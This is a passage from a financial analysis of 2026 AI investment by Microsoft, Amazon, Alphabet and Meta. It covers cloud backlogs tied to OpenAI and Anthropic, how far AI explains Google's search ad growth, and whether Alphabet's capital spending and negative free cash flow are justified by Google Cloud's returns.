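Azure's current sales also depend heavily on OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the September quarter. That equals 30% of Azure's revenue, although it includes a share of OpenAI's own sales, which Microsoft may record outside Azure. *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (dasTECHNO, 2026), an AI-assisted German report on the results, puts OpenAI's contribution in the previous fiscal year at $24.1 billion and says OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June.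 That debt equals more than two months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, so Microsoft has not yet collected some of that revenue in cash.

Analysts at the investment bank Stifel estimated that OpenAI supplied about half of Azure's growth in fiscal 2026, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*. Later figures fit that estimate. In the September quarter, Azure's revenue was $7.7 billion above its quarterly average for the previous fiscal year, and Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $4.0 billion above its average for the same period.

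Stifel's estimate implies that OpenAI supplied $14.7 billion of the $29.3 billion increase in Azure's revenue in fiscal 2026. If Microsoft counted all $24.1 billion from OpenAI as Azure revenue, spending by Azure's other customers grew about 23%, from about $63 billion in fiscal 2025 to $78 billion in fiscal 2026. Azure as a whole grew 40%. Demand from other customers was healthy, but weaker than the overall growth rate suggests.

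#### AWS and its two largest AI customers

In April, Amazon described its main AI contracts by the electric power of the equipment, not by price. OpenAI committed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and Anthropic will secure up to five gigawatts. Calculating either company's share of the backlog would require knowing what it will pay.

Anthropic's prospectus can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on its share of AWS's backlog. According to Sean's article on the prospectus, Anthropic's commitments to three cloud companies total $276 billion. Subtracting the $121.3 billion minimum for Google leaves about $155 billion for the other two, presumably Amazon and Microsoft. If Anthropic owed all of that to Amazon, it would account for 27% of AWS's September backlog. OpenAI's commitment is in addition to that.

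Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its revenue. The backlog equals about three years of sales at the third-quarter rate, which gives the forecast some support. But it also depends on OpenAI and Anthropic being able to pay for capacity that AWS has not built yet.

### How far the three clouds confirm one another

Suppose an AI start-up signs contracts for $1,000 of computing with each of three cloud companies. All three backlogs rise, but an investor who treats the increases as three separate signs of strong demand is counting one start-up's plans three times. If the start-up fails, all three companies will lose the revenue.

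The Information estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the combined backlog of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which would leave around $1 trillion from everyone else. That remainder is good evidence of broad demand. The backlog increases that impressed investors in 2026 are weaker evidence, because so much of the growth at Google and Microsoft seems to have come from a single AI developer at each company.

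Current revenue comes from a wider range of customers. In the third quarter, Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI, and Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing from all its suppliers. Those two amounts equal 18% of the three clouds' revenue. Even if all of Anthropic's spending had gone to these clouds, and neither company had paid them anything a year earlier, the two would account for only about half of the clouds' $39.3 billion increase in revenue. The remaining $19.4 billion would be growth of about 27%.

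That calculation leaves out whatever OpenAI paid Amazon and Google, and including it would lower the 27%. Both AI developers were already large customers a year earlier, though, and accounting for that would raise it. Some of the other customers are also technology companies spending heavily on AI. Meta, for example, agreed in April to use tens of millions of Graviton processor cores at AWS. Even so, growth of around 27% across businesses of this size would be hard to explain without many ordinary companies buying more computing.

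Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also all own shares in Anthropic. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investments in the first quarter, and Microsoft recorded a gain of $3.2 billion on its stake in the June quarter. If Anthropic could not pay for the computing it has ordered, all three companies would probably have to write down their stakes while looking for new customers for the servers.

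## Advertising: how much of the growth can be credited to AI

Google's quarterly advertising revenue grew by $10.4 billion in the year to March 2026, to $77.3 billion, while Google Cloud's grew by $7.8 billion. Pichai credited AI with helping both. If he is right, part of the return on Alphabet's AI spending comes through Search and YouTube and is not included in Google Cloud's revenue.

AI's contribution to advertising growth is much harder to measure. A company that pays to use Gemini is buying AI, but an advertiser is buying the attention of potential customers, and Google sold plenty of that before it offered AI answers.

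| Change on a year earlier | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and other | +19% | +17% | +12% |
| YouTube ads | +11% | +13% | +9% |
| Network ads | −4% | −1% | about −2% |

"Search and other" covers ads on Search and on Google's other services, such as Maps and Gmail. In its April release, Alphabet reported $60.4 billion in revenue from these ads, up $9.7 billion from a year earlier. That increase made up nearly all of the growth in advertising revenue. YouTube ads brought in $9.9 billion, and Network ads, which Google places on other companies' websites and apps, brought in $7.0 billion.

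In July, Alphabet (2026) reported $63.3 billion in revenue from "Search and other". Xinhua reported $63.35 billion for the third quarter. *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026) is the source for YouTube's 9% growth in that quarter. The last Network figure is calculated from the number and price of the ads.

### Help from exchange rates

Some of the growth reported in April came from a weaker dollar. For example, if a French shop spends €1,000 a month on Google ads and the euro rises from $1.05 one year to $1.15 the next, Google's revenue from the shop rises from $1,050 to $1,150 a month.

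Exchange rates lifted Alphabet's total revenue growth from 19% to 22%. Most of that effect came from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where revenue grew 21% in dollars but only 12% at constant exchange rates. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told analysts it was important to keep the exchange-rate effect in mind when judging the ads business.

Alphabet gives no constant-currency growth rate for Search. If exchange rates helped Search in the same proportion as the whole company, Search grew about 16% in constant currency. If the entire $3.0 billion currency benefit went to Google Services, Search grew about 15%. Either rate is strong for a business of this size, but three or four of the 19 percentage points of reported growth came from exchange rates, not AI.

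### Four ways AI could raise revenue

Revenue from search ads depends on four numbers: how many searches people make, the share of searches that show ads, how often people click on those ads, and how much advertisers pay per click. If a search engine handles 1,000 searches, shows ads on 200 of them, and gets 20 clicks at $2 each, it earns $40, or 4 cents per search. A 10% rise in any of the four numbers adds $4 if the other three stay the same. Google's executives argued in April that AI was improving all four.

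#### More searches

Pichai said on the April call that searches were at an all-time high. He credited AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above the usual links, and reported strong growth in AI Mode, a conversational version of Search. Pichai said AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by July.

These are usage totals, and Schindler said on the same April call that searches grow every year, so a record would be expected with or without AI. An increase in the growth rate would be better evidence. Google (2025) reported such an increase for the third quarter of 2025 and attributed it largely to AI Overviews and AI Mode. A year later, Pichai said searches were growing at their fastest pace in five years.

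More searches do not always mean more shopping, though. If Google counts each question in a conversation as a separate search, a person who used to search once for a hotel may now make five searches before booking the same room.

#### Better matching of ads to what people want

Google also uses Gemini to work out what someone is looking for and choose a suitable ad. Schindler said in April that this was making ads nearly 10% more relevant, and gave examples from Maps and Discover, a feed of articles. In July he reported a 20% improvement in showing highly relevant shopping ads.

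Percentages like these probably come from internal tests, which would make them better evidence than usage totals. But Schindler did not explain how Google measures relevance or what it compared the new ads with. He said the change in April had significantly increased user engagement, but gave no figure for clicks or revenue.

#### Automated bidding

With Smart Bidding, an advertiser sets a goal, such as a maximum cost per sale, and Google's software sets the bid for each search. Software that is better at predicting who will buy can bid more for those people and less for everyone else. Schindler said that Google had made more than 20 improvements to its bidding systems in a year and that Gemini now helped match searchers with products, but he gave no measured effect for any of these changes.

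He did give two customers' results for AI Max, a setting that lets Google find more searches for an ad and adapt the ad's wording. Etsy's search volume rose by 10%, and 15% of those searches were new to its business. Hilton's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa got a third more clicks "for a fifth of the spend", and the value of its average booking rose by 55%.

Such anecdotes are weak evidence about the average customer. If Schindler meant that Hilton's spending fell to a fifth of its earlier level, Google earned 80% less from the campaign. More effective ads raise Google's revenue only if advertisers respond by buying more ads or bidding more for each click.

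#### Ads on longer searches

It is easy to choose an ad for someone who searches for "running shoes", but older software had much more trouble with a long question about which shoes suit flat feet, wet trails and a tight budget. Schindler said in April that Gemini had greatly improved Google's ability to show ads on long questions like this.

The potential gain from these searches is large. Anmuth of JP Morgan noted on the call that Google had historically shown ads on only about 20% of searches, and asked how far that share could rise. Schindler saw room for an increase but gave no number. In July he said that AI Max was opening up "billions of net new searches", according to PPC Land (2026). This is another usage total, and we can't tell how much AI added without knowing the revenue from those searches.

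AI is also making such searches more common. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches.

### Why growth alone can't isolate AI's effect

Search revenue can rise because shops have more to spend, prices are going up or the dollar is falling. Retail and finance companies contributed most to the growth in April, and Schindler said it had no single cause. Google makes hundreds of changes to Search and its ads every quarter, many of which may have little to do with generative AI.

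To isolate AI's effect, Google would have to compare similar groups with and without it. It could show AI Overviews to only a random half of its users and compare the ad revenue from each half. It could run the same kind of test on advertisers by giving only a random half of them a new bidding system. Exchange rates and the state of the economy would affect both halves equally, so any large difference would be due to AI.

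On the April call, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked how much of Search's strength came from changes in how people shop and how much from the new AI tools for advertisers. Schindler spoke of an "expansionary moment" for Search and listed new features. He did not say how much of the growth came from each or describe a comparison that would show it.

#### What Google's own estimate implies

On the July call, Schindler gave a figure that comes closer to measuring AI's effect. He said that advertisers who adopt AI Max or Performance Max, a type of campaign that Google's software runs across all its services, get 15% more conversions on average, at a similar return on each dollar they spend on ads. A conversion is a sale or another result the advertiser wants, such as a sign-up.

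This claim allows a rough estimate of how much revenue the two products add. An advertiser who gets 15% more sales at the same return per dollar must be spending about 15% more. In April, campaigns using these products made up just over 30% of customers' spending on Search, which would be about $18 billion over the quarter. If that spending was 15% higher because of the products, they added about $2.4 billion, or about a quarter of Search's $9.7 billion growth.

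The true contribution to that year's growth was probably smaller. Some of the extra spending was already in the 2025 figures, because Performance Max is several years old, and some may have come from advertisers' other Google campaigns. Advertisers also chose whether to adopt the products, and a shop that is more likely to try a new kind of campaign because it is expanding would have seen its sales rise anyway. But the estimate leaves out any revenue from the extra searches and better matching that AI may have brought to other campaigns.

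#### Independent tests of AI Max

PPC Land also describes independent tests, published in November 2025, that compared AI Max with Google's three older ways of matching ads to searches. Within the same campaigns, conversions from AI Max cost more. This comparison is fairer than Google's average because the advertiser, product and period were the same.

AI Max may still be worth its higher cost, because it is meant to find customers whom the older methods miss, and those customers may be profitable even if they cost more to win. These tests also predate AI Max's release from beta in April 2026, and Google says it improved the product before that release. The best outside evidence so far gives advertisers reason to doubt Google's claims but does not establish how much AI Max adds to Google's revenue.

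### The risk that AI answers reduce clicks

AI could also reduce advertising revenue. People who read a good answer at the top of the search page may not scroll down to the ads, and some may ask a chatbot instead of opening Google.

Several studies have found that AI answers reduce clicks. Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, found in February 2026 that top-ranking pages had a 58% lower click-through rate when an AI Overview appeared, up from a 34.5% reduction in its April 2025 study. Montti (2026), in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, reports that a study tracking more than 1,000 people found that Google's AI search sends fewer clicks to websites and that people dislike using it.

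The Ahrefs result is a correlation. Google may show AI Overviews mostly for questions that people can answer without opening a page, such as what temperature a liquid boils at, and those searches would have led to few clicks anyway. Google replies that its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. Both claims can be true, because total clicks can grow while the average search produces fewer.

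Both also concern visits to websites, for which Google is not paid directly, so they are weak evidence about clicks on Google's own ads. They are more relevant to Network ads, because a website with fewer visitors has fewer chances to show them. According to Rijo, Google showed 14% fewer Network ads in the third quarter than a year earlier but charged 14% more for each, so the revenue fell only slightly. Network ads brought in 9% of Google's advertising revenue in the April results, and Search revenue grew by far more than Network revenue fell.

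#### Advertisers who spend less

Some advertisers have cut their spending on Search. In *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, Landymore (2026) retells a *New York Times* report about Marshall Evans, who runs ads for small businesses. Over a year, Evans cut one client's spending on search ads from $2,000 a month to $500 and moved the money to Reddit and streaming services. Like Google's story about Hilton, this anecdote was chosen to make a point, and Search revenue was still growing by 12% when it appeared.

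Search advertising fell from 55% of Alphabet's revenue to just under 50% in the third quarter, dropping below half for the first time, because Google Cloud's revenue had doubled. Landymore also treats this fall as a grim sign, but Search revenue grew by 12%. If Google Cloud had grown at the same rate, search advertising would still have supplied about 56% of the total.

#### Searches that move to chatbots

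Google can lose more advertising revenue when people move from Search to a chatbot, even its own. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users by July and reached a billion by October. In April it carried no ads, so someone who asked it about sofas instead of searching for them brought Google no advertising revenue. Schindler said Google was "not rushing" to add them.

The app does bring in some money from subscriptions. Revenue from subscriptions, platforms and devices rose 19% to $12.4 billion in the April results. Schindler called AI plans a sizable contributor to the growth of Google One, one of several products in that group, but gave no amount. Revenue from AI plans is easier to credit to AI than advertising revenue, because people buy the plans partly to use better AI models.

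### What AI answers cost to produce

An AI answer needs more computing than a list of links, so extra searches are worth less to Google if they produce AI answers. On the April call, Alphabet said it had cut the cost of its core AI responses by more than 30% since moving AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. In July it said AI Mode's answers cost less than at any time since the service began.

These figures are for the cost of each answer, so Google's total bill can still rise. With a 30% saving per answer, it rises whenever the number of answers grows by more than 43%. Alphabet has not published the number of answers or the cost of each.

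Google Services' profits suggest that the cost of running AI answers was manageable. Its operating margin rose from 42.3% to 45.3% in the year to the first quarter, and from about 40% to 41.8% in the year to the second. These margins include that cost, but not most of the cost of developing the AI models. AI answers may still have lowered the margin, but if so, other gains more than offset the effect.

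### Meta's advertising growth

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a useful second case because it earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and has no cloud business comparable to Google's. Any return on its AI spending therefore had to come mainly through ads. Meta reported on the same evening that its revenue had risen 33%. It uses AI to select ads and to choose which posts people see, which keeps them on its apps longer.

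For a company as large as Meta, revenue growth of 33% is encouraging evidence that AI can pay off through advertising. But this evidence has the same weakness as Google's results, because Meta's revenue also depends on exchange rates, the economy, how many users it has and how many ads it shows them.

A weaker dollar and a healthy advertising market would have helped both Meta and Google, so they are unlikely to explain why Meta grew more than twice as fast as Google's advertising business, which grew by 15.5%. Meta may have used AI better, or it may have shown more ads on each visit. YouTube is the part of Google most comparable to Meta, since AI chooses both its videos and its ads, but its ad revenue grew by only 11%. Heavy use of AI was clearly not enough by itself to produce growth like Meta's, which investors did not reward.

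### The slowdown after April

Search revenue grew more slowly in each quarter after April, but exchange rates distort the trend. They added three percentage points to Alphabet's growth in the first quarter, one in the second and almost nothing in the third. If they affected Search similarly, its growth at constant exchange rates held at about 16% in the first two quarters, then slowed to about 12% in the third.

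Ashkenazi had warned in July that the comparison would become harder, because Search growth had started to speed up in the third quarter of 2025. Analysts knew this and still expected 15%, as Gerut reports. The football World Cup ran from 11 June to 19 July, so it helped the second and third quarters almost equally and is not a good explanation either. Search revenue barely changed between those two quarters, whereas it had risen by more than 4% between the same quarters of 2025.

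Alphabet's filing for the third quarter shows that revenue growth slowed because paid clicks grew more slowly, while the average cost per click kept rising. Paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the cost per click rose 4%, which together produce the 12% growth in revenue. Over the first nine months of 2026, clicks rose 11% and the cost per click rose 4%, so clicks must have grown by about 12% or 13% in the first half of the year.

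Searches, meanwhile, were growing faster than at any time in five years. If searches speed up while paid clicks slow down, people must be clicking on fewer ads per search than the earlier trend suggested, though the comparison is inexact because paid clicks also include ads on Maps, Gmail and other services. The record searches that Pichai presented in April as a sign of AI's success were therefore poor evidence of future revenue.

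Google's executives attributed the slowdown partly to AI Mode, which they said still earns less than traditional search (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). They also gave several other reasons (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*).

AI Mode's effect on revenue depends on whether its searches are new or replace ordinary ones. Suppose the invented search engine, which earns 4 cents per ordinary search, adds an AI mode that handles 300 searches and earns 2 cents on each.

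| | All 300 are new | Half are new | None are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches | 1,000 | 850 | 700 |
| AI mode searches | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Total searches | 1,300 | 1,150 | 1,000 |
| Revenue | $46 | $40 | $34 |

In the second case, searches rise by 15% but revenue does not rise. New searches can only add revenue, even if each one earns little, so AI Mode can slow growth only if it replaces some ordinary searches. The executives' explanation in October suggests that it does. Pichai has said that AI Mode increases the total number of searches, but that would be true in both the first and second cases.

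The low earnings may be temporary, since Google was still testing most of its ads for AI Mode in 2026. These ads include discounts that retailers offer during a conversation and sponsored links inside the lists that AI Mode writes. If such ads raised the earnings of the invented engine's AI mode from 2 cents to 3 cents per search, the engine's revenue in the middle case would be $43, and it would be better off than before it introduced AI.

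## Capital spending and free cash flow: whether the returns cover the cost

In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet paid for all its new data centres and chips with cash from its business and had $10.1 billion left over. In the third quarter, when Google Cloud's revenue had doubled from a year earlier, Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than its business brought in.

A fast-growing company can run short of cash even if every project it starts is profitable, so this shortfall does not show that the spending is failing. A rough calculation suggests that Google Cloud's extra profit is large compared with the spending behind it, but the result depends on figures that Alphabet does not publish and on the profit lasting for several years.

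### Cash in the April results

Alphabet's operations brought in $45.8 billion of cash in the first quarter, and it spent $35.7 billion of that on capital spending projects. It also raised $31.1 billion by selling notes, a form of bond. It bought back no shares, whereas it had spent $15.1 billion on buybacks in the same quarter of 2025.

Free cash flow leaves out the cost of buying other companies. Alphabet spent $33.6 billion on acquisitions in the quarter, mostly on Wiz, and subtracting that from its $10.1 billion of free cash flow gives minus $23.5 billion. Alphabet covered the shortfall with new debt, so its cash and marketable securities were $126.8 billion at both the start and the end of the quarter.

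Investors could have seen in April that free cash flow was likely to turn negative. Alphabet expected to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capex in 2026, which left $144 billion to $154 billion for the remaining nine months. That was about $48 billion to $51 billion a quarter, more than the cash its operations had generated in the first quarter.

### Spending plans for 2026 and 2027

In April, Alphabet raised its February forecast by $5 billion to include investment related to Intersect, a developer of energy and data-centre projects that it had bought in March, so the increase was not a response to new demand. In July, Alphabet raised the range again, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Analysts had expected $187.8 billion on average, according to S&P Global (2026). Alphabet kept that range in October.

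Alphabet's April plan was to spend up to $190 billion, about a quarter of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion, which leaves about $335 billion for Microsoft and Meta. The total is only a rough guide to spending on AI in 2026, because Amazon's plan also covers warehouses and Microsoft's financial year ends in June.

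Alphabet has not given a figure for its 2027 capex. It said in April and again in October that capex would increase significantly, and it promised details with its fourth-quarter results. News reports have put the figure at $300 billion. Gerut gives the figure without saying whose forecast it is, while 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), a Chinese news report, presents it as the company's own expectation. AlphaSense's summary of the October call does not include the number, so it is probably an analysts' forecast. It would mean spending about 50% more than in 2026.

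### How free cash flow turned negative

| $ billion | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 36.2 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 27.7 | 22.4 | 5.3 |
| Q3 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Higher capex was the main cause, but it does not explain why the third quarter disappointed analysts. According to 凤凰网, they had expected free cash flow of minus $2.7 billion and capex of $55.1 billion. Alphabet spent less than that on capex, so its operations must have brought in about $10 billion less cash than analysts expected.

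Cash from operations fell 13% from a year earlier even though operating income rose 30%. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, traces most of the difference to working capital, which is cash tied up in items such as unsold stock and customers' unpaid bills. Changes in working capital used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier.

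Some of that will not recur. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine that the European Commission had imposed in 2018 over Android, and without it free cash flow would have been minus $3.9 billion. Alphabet also put $3.2 billion into inventory, which AlphaSense links to the TPU systems Alphabet is preparing to sell. Without both the fine and the inventory spending, free cash flow would have been about minus $0.6 billion.

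The inventory is harder to dismiss than the fine. It rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Alphabet will get the cash back when customers pay for the systems, but if these sales keep growing, it will have to keep adding inventory.

Tax rules made cash flow look better. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Alphabet noted that a new US law allowed faster deductions for research and eligible capital spending. Under such rules, a company that is rapidly increasing its spending pays less tax at first but has fewer deductions left for later years.

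The shortfall was set to grow in the fourth quarter, when Alphabet needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to reach its forecast for the year. If its operations generate $52.4 billion in cash that quarter, as they did in the fourth quarter of 2025, free cash flow for all of 2026 will be about minus $15 billion to minus $25 billion. Barton Crockett's warning in February that it could fall to around $5 billion would then have been too optimistic.

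### New debt and new shares

Alphabet raised far more money in 2026 than it needed to cover this shortfall. Over the first nine months, its operations brought in $127.1 billion, which covered 96% of its capex and left a gap of $4.8 billion. In the same period, it raised about $80 billion from notes and $62 billion from new shares.

#### The June share sale

Alphabet received $49.6 billion from its share sale in June, according to its second-quarter results. Gerut writes that it raised $84.8 billion that month, but that figure includes $40 billion of shares that Alphabet had only arranged to sell later.

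| $ billion | At launch | When priced | After banks bought extra shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sold to the public through banks | 30.0 | 34.75 | 40.0 |
| Shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Shares to be sold gradually on the market | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Total | 80.0 | 84.75 | 90.0 |

Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that advised Alphabet, gives the final amounts in its notice *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). Almost half of the $40 billion sold through banks was preferred stock, which pays a 6.25% annual dividend and converts into ordinary shares in 2029.

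Most of the gradual share sales are meant to cover the tax on shares paid to staff. Employees owe this tax when they receive the shares, and Alphabet holds back some of the shares and pays the tax in cash. In its June announcement of the sale, Alphabet (2026) said it would now issue new shares to replace that cash, and expected to use about $30 billion in this way for 2026. Whatever their stated purpose, these sales free cash that Alphabet can spend on data centres. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, presumably through this programme.

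#### What the money was for

In a presentation to investors, Alphabet (2026) called the sale a "proactive move" and said it would pay for its investments with a balance of operating cash, debt and new shares. Its accounts support that description, because much of the money was still unspent at the end of September, when Alphabet had about $175 billion of cash and securities, not counting shares in listed companies. Alphabet had spent some of the money on acquisitions, and in the first half of the year it also bought $22.1 billion of shares and other securities in private companies.

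The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, wrote in October that Alphabet was now paying for AI with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. That exaggerates the situation in 2026, when operating cash covered nearly all the capex, but it may describe 2027 better. If capex reached $300 billion and operations brought in $180 billion, about as much as in the 12 months to September 2026, Alphabet would have to find $120 billion elsewhere.

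Alphabet's new financing still costs little relative to its profits. Long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion to $125.1 billion in nine months, but interest in the second quarter was $1.3 billion, about 3% of operating income. The number of ordinary shares grew by just over 1% in the first half of the year, so existing shareholders' claim on future profits shrank only slightly. They also went without buybacks, on which Alphabet had spent $28.3 billion in the first half of 2025.

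### A trillion dollars of commitments

At the end of September, Alphabet had also committed to $924.4 billion of future purchases, such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights. It had another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases on data centres and energy projects that had not yet started. Together these come to about $1.08 trillion, or six years of its operating cash flow at the latest rate.

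These commitments are maximum amounts, and AlphaSense notes that Alphabet may pay less where prices or volumes can change. They also overlap with Alphabet's capex plans, because a contract for servers to be delivered in 2027 is part of both. Adding the commitments to the capex forecasts would count some spending twice.

On top of the $1.08 trillion, Rijo reports $98.5 billion of guarantees covering other companies' data centres and power equipment, compared with $28.4 billion for data centres alone at the end of March.

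The commitments are nearly twice Google Cloud's backlog, which AlphaSense puts at $561 billion. The two amounts need not match, since Alphabet also buys equipment for Search, YouTube and its own research. But Alphabet has promised to buy a great deal of equipment that no customer has yet contracted to use, and it would struggle to cut spending quickly if demand weakened.

### Why profitable growth can use up cash

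Amazon's Andy Jassy argues that fast growth depresses free cash flow even when each project is profitable. A cloud company pays for land, buildings and chips before customers start paying, then earns revenue from them for years. As long as it starts more projects each year, spending on new ones can exceed the cash coming in from old ones.

Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capex in 2026, and AWS's operating income in the third quarter was $6.3 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $25 billion at an annual rate. But much of that increase came from equipment bought in earlier years, and much of the equipment bought in 2026 would only begin to earn money later. So comparing the two figures is a poor way to judge whether the equipment from either period is a good investment.

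To see how this works over a longer period, suppose the company buys one of the invented $600 servers in the first year, two in the second, and four in every year after that. At a rent of $250, each server brings in $160 of cash a year for six years. The last row shows the same purchases at a rent of $200, when each server returns less than 3% a year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
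| Servers bought | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Servers running | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Free cash flow, rent of $250 | −440 | −720 | −1,280 | −640 | 0 | 640 | 1,120 | 1,440 |
| Free cash flow, rent of $200 | −490 | −870 | −1,630 | −1,190 | −750 | −310 | 20 | 240 |

Jassy's argument is correct for the company that charges $250. Each server is a good investment, yet free cash flow gets worse for three years. It improves as soon as purchases stop growing, and by the eighth year the company has recovered everything it has spent.

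In the first three years, though, the company with the bad investment also reports an operating profit and deeply negative free cash flow. The difference becomes obvious only after growth stops. Alphabet expects its capex to rise significantly again in 2027, so investors are unlikely to be able to tell which company it resembles before 2028.

#### When the argument fails

The argument depends on later projects earning as much as earlier ones. If the company rents out its first servers at $250 but has to charge $200 for the rest because rivals have also expanded, its early results will make the later purchases look more profitable than they are.

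It also assumes that the equipment lasts. If better chips made each server worthless after three years, the company buying four a year would never have more than 12 running. Once it had 12, it would collect $1,920 a year and spend $2,400 just to replace old servers, so free cash flow would stay at minus $480 a year even with every server rented at $250.

A company must also be able to pay its bills until it recovers the money it has invested. The invented company charging $250 has to find $3,080 from elsewhere by the end of its fourth year, and if lenders refuse, it may have to leave its data centres half-built. This is a small risk for Alphabet, which has a very profitable advertising business and plenty of cash, but a serious one for a young AI company that relies on new investors.

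### A rough return on a year of capex

Free cash flow cannot show whether the returns cover the cost while spending is growing, so it is more useful to compare the extra profit with the capex that made it possible. Google Cloud's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was $7.5 billion higher than a year earlier, or $30 billion at an annual rate. New equipment takes time to start earning, so a reasonable comparison is with the $110 billion Alphabet spent on capex in the year to March 2026. The extra profit is an annual return of 27% on that spending, after depreciation but before tax.

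The invented server shows how high this figure needs to be. To return 8% a year on its $600 price, the server has to bring in about $130 a year after running costs. Subtracting $100 of depreciation leaves operating income of about $30, or 5% of the price. The threshold is also close to 5% for equipment that lasts three years and for buildings that last 20. Google Cloud's 27% is far above that, provided the profit lasts as long as the equipment.

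The same calculation in April would have given a return of 23%. Google Cloud's operating income had risen by $4.4 billion, or about $18 billion a year, and Alphabet had spent about $78 billion on capex in the year to September 2025. The return had not fallen by October even though spending had grown, which is some evidence that the newer projects were earning as much as the older ones.

#### How the result changes

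The 27% figure includes all of Alphabet's capex, which makes Google Cloud look worse than it should, because Search, YouTube and AI research use much of the equipment. Leaving out the cost of developing AI models has the opposite effect. Alphabet-level costs, mostly for that work, were roughly $3 billion a quarter higher than a year earlier, or $12 billion a year.

The annual cost also depends on the servers' useful life. Servers made up 60% of spending on technical infrastructure in the first quarter. If they made up the same share of the $110 billion, their depreciation would be $11 billion a year over six years or $22 billion a year over three.

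| Google Cloud's extra operating income as a share of capex | Half of capex assigned to Cloud | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 55% | 36% | 27% |
| Minus half the rise in research costs | 44% | 29% | 22% |
| Minus the whole rise in research costs | 33% | 22% | 16% |
| With new servers lasting three years | 45% | 26% | 17% |
| Minus the whole rise, and with three-year servers | 23% | 12% | 6% |

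Every result is above 5%, though the harshest test gives a figure only slightly above it. An even stricter test would charge Google Cloud with all of the Alphabet-level costs, about $31 billion a year, rather than only the recent rise. That would cancel out the $30 billion gain, but it would also deduct the whole research budget from a single year's growth.

The return also depends on which period's capex is used. It rises from 27% to 39% with capex from six months earlier, and falls to 19% with capex from six months later. Alphabet does not say when particular machines began to serve customers, so the spending and the profit cannot be matched exactly.

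Some of the extra profit came from sources other than that capex. Google Cloud spread its staff costs over more revenue, sold TPU systems that count as inventory, rented capacity from other companies, and benefited from older equipment.

#### What Alphabet could disclose

The range of estimated returns would narrow most if Alphabet published the share of its capex, or of its computing capacity, that serves Google Cloud's customers. Attributing half of the capex to Google Cloud instead of all of it doubles the estimated return. It would also help if Alphabet published Google Cloud's share of depreciation, the profit on TPU systems and a separate figure for the cost of AI research.

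Alphabet presumably has all of these figures. AlphaSense reports that management expects a return on invested capital "meaningfully above its cost of capital", and Alphabet could hardly estimate that return without them. The company has not published its estimate.

Using figures for Alphabet as a whole avoids dividing capex and research costs between its businesses. Excluding European fines from both years, its operating income in the third quarter was about $6.9 billion higher than a year earlier, or $27 billion annualized. That is 25% of the $110 billion, after deducting all research costs. But that figure includes all the growth in advertising profit, some of which would have happened without the AI spending.

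#### How long the profit has to last

All these percentages hold only if one quarter's profit continues. Depreciation on the $110 billion is about $13 billion a year if the servers last six years and everything else lasts 20. Adding that back to the extra $30 billion of operating income gives about $43 billion of cash a year before tax.

At that rate, Alphabet would recover its $110 billion in about two and a half years, or about three including an 8% cost of capital. If Google Cloud had to bear the whole rise in research costs, it would need a little over four years. Counting from the third quarter of 2026, its extra profit would have to last until the second half of 2029, or until late 2030 if it bore those research costs.

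Google Cloud earned the third-quarter profit while computing capacity was scarce. If prices fell sharply in 2028, it could miss both dates even with every server in use. The lower prices would also reduce the return on the much larger sums Alphabet is spending on newer equipment.

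## How share prices reacted and what that can show

Alphabet's shares rose 10% the day after the April results and fell 12.6% the day after the October results, even though Google Cloud's growth rate had risen from 63% to 103% between the two reports. Investors were pricing the whole company, including Search, and comparing each set of results with what they already expected, so neither move directly measures the return on AI spending.

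### The moves after the April results

News reports give different figures for Alphabet's rise because they measured it at different times.

| New York time | Alphabet's rise since the close on 29 April |
|---|---|
| Evening of 29 April | 6% to 7% |
| Opening on 30 April | more than 6% |
| 1:05 p.m. | 8.4% |
| An hour before the close | 9.1% |
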